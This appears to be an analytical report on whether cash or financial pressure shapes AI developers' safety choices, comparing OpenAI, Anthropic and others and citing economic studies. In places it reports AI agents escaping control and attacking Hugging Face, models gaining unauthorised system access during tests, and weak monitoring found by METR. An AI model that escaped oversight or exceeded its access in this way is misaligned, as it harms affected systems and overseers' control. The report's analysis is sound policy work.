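California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). According to the California Department of Justice, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment it should have known was flawed, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

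Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". "Growth" could mean revenue, users or the size of the company, and "rapid model development" describes racing at least as well as it describes financial pressure. The opening of the complaint doesn't connect either one to a particular budget, deadline or funding round. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes them but may not yet be able to prove them.

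The complaint includes one apparent admission by OpenAI, which reportedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a number, although the phrase "lost control" may be the state's, and the incidents may range from trivial to serious. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas on most other questions with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the state had seen few internal documents when it described OpenAI's culture. OpenAI also paused training for two weeks after the attack and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which does not fit the accusation well.

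If the case goes ahead, the state can demand records showing who approved the tests, whether anyone asked for a more secure environment and why any request was refused. An email rejecting a $2 million security upgrade to save money would be much better evidence of financial pressure than anything in the complaint, while one rejecting it because it would take three weeks would suggest haste instead.

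Families of ChatGPT users have made a more specific allegation about testing. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch ahead of Google, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Seven more suits in November 2025 made similar claims about the launch. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and says ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help.

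The Washington Post reported in July 2024, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI's Preparedness team had a single week for its tests. The claim about one week in the eight complaints isn't new evidence from inside OpenAI, so it adds little independent support to the Post's report. OpenAI said in 2024 that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. Outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for more than two months before the launch. This account and the Post's can both be true because they describe different testers.

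Raine's parents also connect the early launch to money, citing the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion. OpenAI announced the higher figure in March 2025, ten months after the launch, so managers couldn't have known it in May 2024, though they may have hoped for a similar valuation. The parents' allegation about Google is better supported, because OpenAI launched the day before Google's conference. Test schedules and messages from that spring could show whether anyone also mentioned investors, but the public may never see them if OpenAI settles.

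### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's S-1 is the longest account any AI developer has given investors of how safety affects its business. Nolan reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) puts the risk discussion at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

Anthropic warns investors that safety measures may reduce its revenue growth and that its directors' duties to the public may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. It also admits that pursuing commercial success can undermine safety. It says its success depends on having the best models, whose abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" protections.

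The most useful passage, as reported by EconoTimes, describes how Anthropic delayed the pre-training of a new frontier model (the first and largest stage of training) by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic gives no cost for the delay in that account. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. On the deliberately high assumption that all of that growth came from new models, running a month behind would cost $1.8 billion in revenue a quarter until the company caught up. The real cost was probably far lower, since existing models also won customers.

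Even so, Anthropic had a commercial reason to delay as well as a safety one. Model weights are among its most valuable property, and a thief could sell them or use them to compete with it, so even a company with no interest in public safety would want to protect them. The delay does show that neither the need for sales nor the fear of rivals was strong enough to make Anthropic start training with security it considered inadequate.

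Safety also helps Anthropic sell itself. On the cover of the S-1, it tells investors that its legal structure is "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic has long had little to lose by talking about existential risk, because this sets it apart from competitors, but that repeating it in a prospectus is different because the company is legally accountable for what it says there.

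Legal liability encourages companies to warn too much. SEC rules require a company to describe the main risks to its investors. If something later goes wrong, shareholders will look for a danger that the company failed to mention, so its lawyers mention as many as they can. A company has little reason to leave out a warning that safety "may" reduce revenue, and Anthropic would include it whether or not safety had ever cost it money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing, despite its length, contains little about risks to everyone else, but the law didn't require Anthropic to describe those.

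Statements about the past, such as a claim of a month's delay, deserve more trust than warnings of possible delays because they can be proved wrong. Courts have also allowed shareholders to sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened, which gives Anthropic a reason to disclose real incidents. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and that in one case a model had obtained administrator access and seen someone's personal information.

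The duty to keep a filing current can also lead a company to disclose new information. On 2 November, according to Rijo, Anthropic added a statement to its week-old filing that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Investors needed to know this because meeting the definition could bring further safety requirements, but the filing also informed the public.

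Outsiders can also look for other changes between versions of a filing. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. Companies must make such drafts public before they start marketing their shares. The SEC normally releases its staff's letters and the company's replies at least 20 business days after finishing its review, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. If SEC staff asked Anthropic to explain what safety costs it, the question and answer would be more informative than another warning in the filing.

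Accounting rules don't require Anthropic to report safety spending separately. The closest figure to have come out of the filing is $9.7 billion for research computing in the first half of 2026, which covers both safety experiments and work to make models more capable. Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX report their AI spending within much larger businesses, which makes their safety budgets even harder to find.

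### A pause after the share offering

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, so that safety and security work could keep up. If shareholders complain that the pause hurts revenue, Anthropic can reply that it warned them in the prospectus, in general terms, that safety measures might do so.

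Anthropic may have cynically waited until investors had paid or, more charitably, the new money may have made a pause easier to afford. In either case, finance would be part of the decision. But Anthropic already had plenty of cash in September, and it had warned on 2 November that it was close to a threshold in its own policy, which could explain the date regardless of the shares. Internal messages from October would show whether managers had already planned the pause and were delaying the announcement.

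In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down its willingness to do so in the S-1. An outsider can put more weight on specific facts on which the essay and the S-1 agree than on the tone of either.

### Who can overrule whom

The prospectus is most reliable on voting rights, because anyone can check them against the company's charter. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors and can remove them, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The founders hold a majority of the general vote through a special share that pays them nothing. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes,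 so suppliers that have invested in Anthropic can't vote for faster launches, though they could still apply pressure through their computing contracts.

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees may hold much of their wealth in Anthropic shares, so the people best placed to remove a cautious board would also lose money if caution lowered the share price. They may care more about safety than ordinary shareholders do, and many joined for that reason, but the legal structure doesn't remove their conflict of interest.

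As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, but Delaware law doesn't tell its directors how much weight to give each. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The headline of ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) says that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room". The board could lawfully delay a model for safety and lose billions, or decide that the delay was too expensive, so the company's legal form doesn't predict which it would choose.

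### What safety laws make developers publish

SB 53 comes closest to requiring developers to explain their safety decisions. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. When it launches a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require it to publish what the tests cost, how long they took or who wanted longer tests.

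The justification will usually be the company's best argument for the change, which may not be what persuaded its managers. The law bans misleading statements but excuses those that a company made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that drops a test because it is expensive, and also believes that the test finds little, can publish only the second reason without saying anything false.

The rule also doesn't cover every safety policy. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate framework, so its explanation for dropping its commitment to pause was voluntary.

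Some of the most useful information goes only to officials. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 2027 the office will publish annual reports on these incidents, but the figures will be anonymous and combined. Outsiders will be able to see whether incidents are rising across the industry, but not match them to one company's funding rounds.

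Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act closely into line with California's SB 53. The act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers. That office could compare a company's statements in the two states, but the act adds no duty to disclose budgets.

The European Union's code of practice is the only one of the three that deals directly with resources. Companies don't have to sign it, and Meta refused to, but signing is a simple way to show compliance with the binding AI Act. Signatories promise to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. They must also send the AI Office a report on each covered model that justifies their decision to release it. The office could therefore ask, for example, why a safety team received half the computing power it requested. Since August 2026 it has also been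 able to fine a company that gives misleading information. The public has no right to ask such questions, and signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

### METR's look at withheld material

An outside reviewer with access to unpublished material can show how much a published report leaves out. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR had access to examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report.

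METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

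In this case the published material made a safeguard look better than it was. A wish to impress investors before the November listing could explain the omission, but so could security concerns, because examples of what a monitor misses would help people, and perhaps models, evade it. Anthropic also let METR see the examples and publish an unflattering judgement six days before the S-1 became public. A company trying to hide weak monitoring from investors would have had good reason to prevent that.

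METR was judging the level of risk, and nobody had asked it to find out why the monitoring was weak. Anthropic might have spent too little on it, launched before it was ready or found the problem hard. An evaluator with the same access could ask the monitoring team what it had requested in the past year, what it received and who turned down the rest.

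## Comparing developers with ample and scarce cash

If a shortage of money makes AI developers careless, richer developers should be more careful than poorer ones, and a poor developer should improve once it has money. Outsiders can roughly check both predictions using published accounts and two indexes that score companies on safety and openness.

### How the indexes score companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence until 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to give each company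 an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

The evidence consists mostly of public documents and companies' answers to a survey, which the institute can't verify. It warns that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. A company also gains credit for answering the survey and for having a legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit, so its score partly reflects things other than care, including how it has arranged its finances.

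Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how open 13 companies are about their main models, giving one point for each of 100 pieces of information disclosed. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

A company earns one point on the index for publishing its water use, and the same for publishing its tests for dangerous behaviour. It earns the point for those tests even if the results were bad, but gets nothing for thorough tests it doesn't publish. Scores also depend on the effort a company puts into reporting. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), the centre that runs the index, Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports, while the researchers had to compile reports for Anthropic and xAI from public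 sources. Companies that wrote their own generally scored higher.

### Rich and poor developers

The table sets these scores beside each company's finances for 2025. The fourth column gives one year of capital spending for Google, Meta and Microsoft, which build many of their own data centres. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it gives the total they had promised to pay over many years, so the two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable.

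| Company | Cash and short-term investments, end of 2025 | Operating result, 2025 | Capital spending or commitments | Safety index (out of 4.3) | Transparency index (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $127 billion | $129 billion profit | $91 billion spent in 2025 | 2.01 | 41 |
| Meta | $82 billion | $83 billion profit | $72 billion spent in 2025 | 1.32 | 31 |
| Microsoft (year to June 2025) | $95 billion | $129 billion profit | $88 billion spent, including leases | Not graded | Declined to take part |
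| OpenAI | About $25 billion | $20.9 billion loss | More than $665 billion committed | 2.28 | 35 |
| Anthropic | $20 billion | About $8 billion loss | $895 billion committed | 2.66 | 46 |
| xAI | Raised $20 billion in January 2026 | Reportedly used $7.8 billion of cash in nine months | Now part of SpaceX's accounts | 0.65 | 14 |

The richer companies did not consistently score better. Pairing each of the two rich companies that have scores with each of the three poorer ones gives six comparisons. The rich company scored better in two of them on the safety index, both against xAI, and in three on the transparency index, the number expected by chance.

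Meta fits the theory least well. Its operating profit rose from $69 billion in 2024 to $83 billion in 2025, yet its transparency score fell by 29 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Harder questions explain part of the fall, since 55 of the 100 were new, but Google lost only 6 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. The two richer companies, Meta and Google, lost an average of 17.5 points, compared with 9.5 for OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly because of Meta.

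AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up with a tiny fraction of Google's money, scored 66 on the same index. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much a company prioritizes transparency.

The results of a direct test of safeguards did not match developers' wealth either. The research group FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that safeguards on models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood its attacks, while those on models from Google and xAI did not.

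Companies are also hard to classify by cash because their holdings can change quickly. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments grew from $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $122 billion by the end of June 2026, more than the table lists for Meta or Microsoft. Anthropic was therefore short of cash compared with them when Stanford scored it, but no longer was when the Future of Life Institute did.

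But Anthropic is less secure than its cash alone suggests. *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026) reports that, of the company's commitments at the end of September, $69.8 billion was due within 12 months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments not included in the stated total. The $69.8 billion due within 12 months is close to Meta's capital spending for 2025, but Meta had a large operating profit to help pay for its spending.

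xAI became part of a much larger company when SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and its safety grade fell from D to F that summer. That is the opposite of what the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence. SpaceX listed its shares after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, and xAI had also stopped answering the institute's survey.

### Why six companies are too few

Suppose that the institute had graded Microsoft too, and that all three rich companies had finished ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The number of ways to choose which three of six companies take the top three places is

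6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20

If money made no difference and every order of the six companies were equally likely, the three rich ones would take the top three places in 1 case out of 20. That result, with a one-sided probability of 5%, is the strongest evidence the ranking could provide. If a poor company took third place and a rich one fourth, the chance of a result at least that favourable to the rich would be 10%.

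Only five companies were graded, two rich in cash (Google and Meta) and three short of it. That allows 10 possible arrangements, so the two rich companies would take the top two places by chance 10% of the time. The actual results fall far short of that. Google and Meta came third and fourth on the safety index, and 8 of the 10 arrangements would give them a combined rank at least that good. They came second and fourth on the transparency index, a combined rank that 6 of the 10 would match or beat.

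The result depends on how xAI is classified. If xAI counts as rich because of SpaceX, the two remaining poor companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, hold the top two places on the safety index. This perfect split is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and it also has a 10% probability of occurring by chance. An investigator who classified xAI after seeing the scores could make the evidence look neutral or damning for the theory.

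These results don't rule out an effect of money. Anthropic and xAI both lost billions in 2025, yet their safety scores differ by 2.01 points, and Google's and Meta's differ by 0.69. If ample cash typically raised a score by half a point, differences of that size could easily hide it. The two indexes also aren't independent evidence, because they cover the same companies and draw on many of the same documents.

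A change that both rich and poor companies make can be more informative than their ranking. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Google and Meta could have paid their bills without doing so. Some of the four made their remaining commitments depend on competitors' conduct, so rivalry explains the shared change better than a cash shortage does. Each company may also have had its own reasons.

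### OpenAI before and after its 2026 funding round

Following one company through a change in its finances avoids some of these problems, because its founders and legal structure stay much the same.

OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round in February 2026, and the round had grown to $122 billion by the end of March. Not all of this money was immediately available. Amazon, for example, had made $35 billion of its $50 billion conditional. Still, managers knew from then on that the company had far more funding than before.

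| Period | OpenAI's finances | Main safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | Raising the round | Launched GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed misalignment safeguards, but limited API access; closed the Mission Alignment team |
| April to July | Round completed; second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion | Gave SecureBio eight days with GPT-5.5; limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at first; put safety teams under research; ran the tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face |
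| August and September | Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion | Slowed Astra's release; held back its largest training run; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October and November | Run-rate revenue flat at about $50 billion | Published a full safety report on an update to two models; admitted outside assessors; released GPT-6.2 |

OpenAI made its most cautious decisions more than four months after the round, but within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. If money had been the main obstacle to more careful work, some improvement might have appeared in the spring. The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 doesn't count, because the US government had asked for it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The attack therefore explains the later caution better than the funding does.

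But the funding round may have made that caution possible. Without the new money, a training delay in August could have threatened OpenAI's ability to pay for computing, and managers might have continued training. The dates can't rule this out, because nobody knows how a poorer OpenAI would have responded to the same attack.

OpenAI's results are also hard to divide into good and bad periods. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Because revenue grew faster, the loss fell from $1.50 to $1.09 for each dollar of sales. The adjusted figures exclude employees' share-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter. An investigator could describe OpenAI as under more financial pressure in September than in June based on its total loss,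 or under less based on its loss per dollar of sales.

The flat revenue that followed allows a test of the opposite case. A company that had missed its sales target would be expected to loosen expensive safeguards or hurry its launches. No published decision from October or November clearly shows either, and admitting outside assessors suggests the reverse. But two months is a short time, and OpenAI had another reason to look careful, because California had subpoenaed it in September and sued it in November. Managers could also have cut internal tests without outsiders noticing.

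### Anthropic's funding and its loss-making quarter

Anthropic's cash changed even more dramatically, so its case should be a better test.

| Period | Anthropic's finances | Main safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 11 February 2026 | Began the year with $20 billion | Launched Opus 4.6 after giving UK AISI three working days and without a formal assessment from Apollo |
| 12 February to 30 June | Two funding rounds; $122 billion by the end of June | Dropped its general commitment to pause; refused the Pentagon's terms; kept Mythos off general sale; let its trust request outside reviews; released Fable 5 with strict safeguards |
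| July to September | Slower growth and an operating loss of $567 million | Released Fable 5.1 with a wider safety margin |
| October and November | Raised about $79 billion by listing its shares | Released Fable 5.2; paused the general release of new advanced models |

More money did not lead to uniformly safer choices. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause soon after its February funding round. But it also withheld its Mythos model from ordinary customers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. The restriction must have cost Anthropic sales, and a company with little cash might have found it harder to accept, so this decision fits the theory better than the dropped commitment does.

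The institute's grades don't settle whether ample cash improves safety. Anthropic and OpenAI raised large sums from investors between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, but neither company's grade improved. Anthropic stayed at C+, and OpenAI fell from C+ to C in the summary table, although the text of the same report still gives it a C+. Meta, which already had ample profits, rose from D to D+. The institute stopped collecting evidence only six days after Anthropic announced its May funding round, which is too soon for new safety staff or better tests to have made a difference.

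The third quarter doesn't test what Anthropic does when money runs short, because its operating loss was about 0.4% of the cash, short-term investments and credit it had available. Nolan reports that, excluding share-based pay and the charges for its donation scheme, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% a quarter earlier. The more realistic source of pressure was growth, which slowed from 144% to 47% a quarter shortly before the company sold shares to the public.

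Anthropic still widened Fable 5.1's safety margin during that quarter, which counts against the idea that slower growth quickly leads to weaker safeguards. But managers may have settled the design before they knew the quarter's results, and the model needed stronger filters anyway because of its hacking ability.

Competition also contributed to the slower growth. Anthropic said that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI was cutting its own prices aggressively at the time. If Anthropic had shortened its tests that autumn, an outsider would have struggled to tell whether the cause was slower growth or competition from OpenAI.

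The lists for both companies mix launches, policies and staffing. A fairer before-and-after comparison would use one measure for every release, such as how long METR had to test OpenAI's models or how long UK AISI had to test Anthropic's, but most of the public figures date from before the companies received the new money.

### Other differences between the companies

Founders' beliefs, rather than cash, could explain the scores. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted a stronger focus on safety, and they would probably have run a careful company however much cash it had. But beliefs alone don't reliably predict the scores. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years and signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause, yet xAI has the lowest scores in the table.

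The type of customer a developer serves may matter more than its cash. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were more open than those selling to consumers. Business customers can demand documents before signing a contract, which users of a free chatbot can't do. This might help explain Anthropic's lead, since it sells mainly to businesses. But the pattern rests largely on IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, which makes AI for corporate use. Amazon, which the researchers also placed in the business group, scored close to the average.

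OpenAI can help separate the effect of business customers on transparency from the effect of ample cash. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company now gets most of its revenue from businesses but still makes heavy losses. If business customers, rather than ample cash, make a company open, OpenAI's transparency score should rise before it becomes profitable.

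A large parent company has more to lose from a scandal. If Gemini helped someone commit an atrocity, Google could lose advertisers and attract regulators to its search business, so its managers have a reason to be cautious that a start-up lacks. They also have a reason to keep test results private, because rich companies are attractive targets for lawsuits and a lawyer suing Google can quote any failed test it publishes. Wealth could therefore lower a company's score on both indexes even if it led the company to test more.

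Finally, a rich company can give a particular team a tight budget. Alphabet's operating profit in 2025 was nearly $15 million an hour, so an extra $50 million for safety tests would cost it about three and a half hours of profit. A manager with a fixed budget of $400 million would have to give up an eighth of it to pay for the same tests. That manager might cut other tests for lack of money even though the company has plenty, and the shortage would reflect the priorities of whoever set the budget.

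*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) argues that commercial incentives steer safety research at rich and loss-making companies alike. The study covered 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Only 4% of those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with high-stakes problems in everyday use, such as medical advice or persuasion. Companies may avoid these subjects because the findings could hurt sales. But the share was only 6% among university researchers, who have no such products to protect, so commercial incentives can explain at most a small part of the neglect.

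Published budgets would show which safety teams are short of resources. One of Stanford's 100 questions is how a company divides its computing power among the teams that build and release its models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most three points on the group of 34 questions that includes this one, which covers the resources behind a model.

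## Statistical studies of money and safety in other industries

Six AI developers are too few to show whether money affects safety. Economists have far more data on airlines, factories and mines, because these industries contain many companies and the law requires them to report accidents or injuries. The results may not carry over to AI, but they give some idea of how large an effect to expect and how much data it takes to detect it.

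### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She measured their finances by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She measured safety by counting accidents, defined as events that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's margin, so that the cost of an accident couldn't explain a low margin.

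Rose found that when an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation in her data), it had about 7.4% fewer accidents per departure the next year. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link was stronger when she compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it is unlikely to be explained by some airlines having managers who were good at both making money and preventing crashes.

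The estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only about 980 accidents. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from roughly 15% fewer accidents to 0.6% more. Earlier researchers, who studied fewer airlines over shorter periods, had found little correlation. Rose found the clearest link at small airlines and no clear link at the six largest. She suggests that the largest may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the large airlines in their access to capital, but regulators have inspected airlines for decades and are only beginning to inspect AI companies.

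Rose had no data on what airlines spent on safety, so she could show that accidents increased after years of low profits, but not that airlines had cut maintenance or training.

*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) found that airlines in financial distress also mishandle more baggage and arrive late more often. Bankruptcy affected quality differently from distress, so it would be a mistake to group all troubled airlines together. A bankrupt American airline can suspend many of its debt payments and keep flying, which may relieve some of the pressure. A lost suitcase isn't a safety failure, and an airline might let its baggage service decline specifically to protect maintenance, but bags go missing every day, so researchers can detect a decline in service that accidents are too rare to reveal. Outages and slow customer support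 might reveal a similar decline at an AI developer.

### Debt and workplace injuries

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied a much larger sample of 2,251 American companies with 25,380 workplaces from 2002 to 2009, matching each workplace's injury records to its parent company's accounts. When a company's debt-to-assets ratio rose by 22 percentage points (again one standard deviation), injuries per hour worked were about 5.6% higher the following year. That is larger than existing estimates of the effect of a safety inspection that ends in a penalty.

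The evidence on cash was weaker. Companies with more cash and higher cash flow had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. Ranking AI developers by cash could similarly mislead, because other differences between the companies may explain their safety decisions.

Debt and injuries could also rise together for reasons other than a shortage of money. Heavy machinery is dangerous and also good collateral, so companies that use it can borrow more. A fast-growing company may have inexperienced workers as well as large loans. Ideally, researchers would take two identical companies, give money to one at random and see whether its injuries fell. Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that came close to this experiment and analysed each with difference-in-differences.

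In 2004 the United States let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, a windfall only for those that had such profits. When credit became scarce in 2007 and 2008, it most hurt companies whose debts happened to come due then. The third event was the rise and fall of oil prices, which should affect injuries at a chemical plant owned by an oil company mainly by changing how much money the parent company has.

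| Event | Change in injuries | Scaled to one standard deviation of cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | About 2.4% fewer | 8.7% fewer | In one of two models, not statistically significant when the comparison workplaces came from the same industry |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | About 2.8% more | 11.9% more | Injury trends in the two groups already differed before the crisis |
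| Oil prices, 2002–2009 | About 2.2% fewer when the price doubled | 8.4% fewer | Only 19 oil companies |

Cohn and Wardlaw emphasise the scaled figures, but these depend on estimates of how much cash each event moved. The measured changes were only 2% or 3%. None of the three tests is convincing alone, but together they are fairly strong, because the events hit different companies and any rival explanation would have to produce the same pattern three times by coincidence.

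Lenders can also apply pressure directly when a company breaks a covenant, a condition in its loan agreement, because the breach gives them a say in how the company operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety for rank-and-file workers got worse after such breaches and attributes the change to the cost cuts that creditors demand. But companies usually break covenants because business is bad, so it is hard to separate the creditors' influence from the effects of bad business.

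### Earnings targets at healthy companies

A company with plenty of cash can still be under financial pressure, because investors punish it for missing analysts' earnings forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share. Earlier research had found that such companies more often manipulate their earnings to meet forecasts. The study covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 2002 to 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

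*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that the injury rate was roughly 12% higher at companies that just met their earnings forecasts than at other companies. The comparison group included companies that missed their forecasts badly, and these had fewer injuries than the companies that just met theirs. A general shortage of money therefore explains the pattern poorly.

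Caskey and Ozel found signs of two causes. Injuries rose where output per worker rose and where the company had cut discretionary spending, such as training and supervision. Companies don't publish their safety budgets, so Caskey and Ozel used discretionary spending per employee as a proxy. The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at companies that relied on government contracts, which often exclude bidders with poor safety records.

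The main objection is that the researchers sorted companies by reported earnings, not by the pressure managers felt. A company that strained to reach its forecast and failed counts as a miss, which would hide part of the effect. Forecasts also weren't assigned at random, so companies whose earnings come in just above forecast may differ from others in ways that also affect injuries.

Later studies have mostly had similar findings. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 study in which injury rates were 10% higher at companies that short sellers (investors who bet on a falling share price) had targeted. It also describes 2020 research in which safety improved during the two years after private-equity firms took listed companies private. That improvement is consistent with the idea that quarterly forecasts harm safety, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence on debt, because private-equity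 buyers usually add a lot of debt to the companies they buy.

Airlines show a similar pattern around targets. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that accidents were most likely when an airline's results were close to its profit goal. Each 10% deviation from the goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This partly conflicts with Rose's finding that lower profits mean more accidents. The findings can be partly reconciled because Madsen compared airlines with their own recent performance, so an airline can lose money every year and still be on target.

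Madsen doubts that people consciously decide to cut safety spending in order to hit a target. Caskey and Ozel also think managers and workers lose sight of safety while concentrating on the target. If that is right, financial pressure could affect an AI developer's testing without anyone writing a memo that could leak, and the managers involved could sincerely deny it.

These results are especially relevant to Anthropic, which has plenty of cash but has also had investors' expectations to meet since it listed its shares in November. OpenAI isn't listed, but the revenue forecast it reportedly gave potential investors sets a similar kind of target for its managers.

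The effect is also too small to establish the cause of any single case. If earnings pressure causes the whole 12% difference, then 100 of every 112 injuries at the companies under pressure would have happened anyway, and the chance that pressure caused any particular injury is about 11%. A critic who blames an earnings target for one rushed AI launch therefore needs evidence specific to that launch.

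### Booms can be dangerous too

A company can become less safe when it has the chance to earn more. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines using swings in world commodity prices, which no single mine controls. When prices rose, injury rates and breaches of safety rules rose substantially. At higher prices, stopping production to fix a hazard costs a mine more in lost sales. But injuries fell when a shock increased only a mine's cash flow.

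A price boom therefore has opposing effects on safety, and in these mines the wish to keep producing was usually stronger. In a related finding from the car industry, Shah, Ball and Netessine's *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* identifies heavy use of a plant's capacity as one cause of later recalls. A plant running at full capacity is unlikely to be short of customers.

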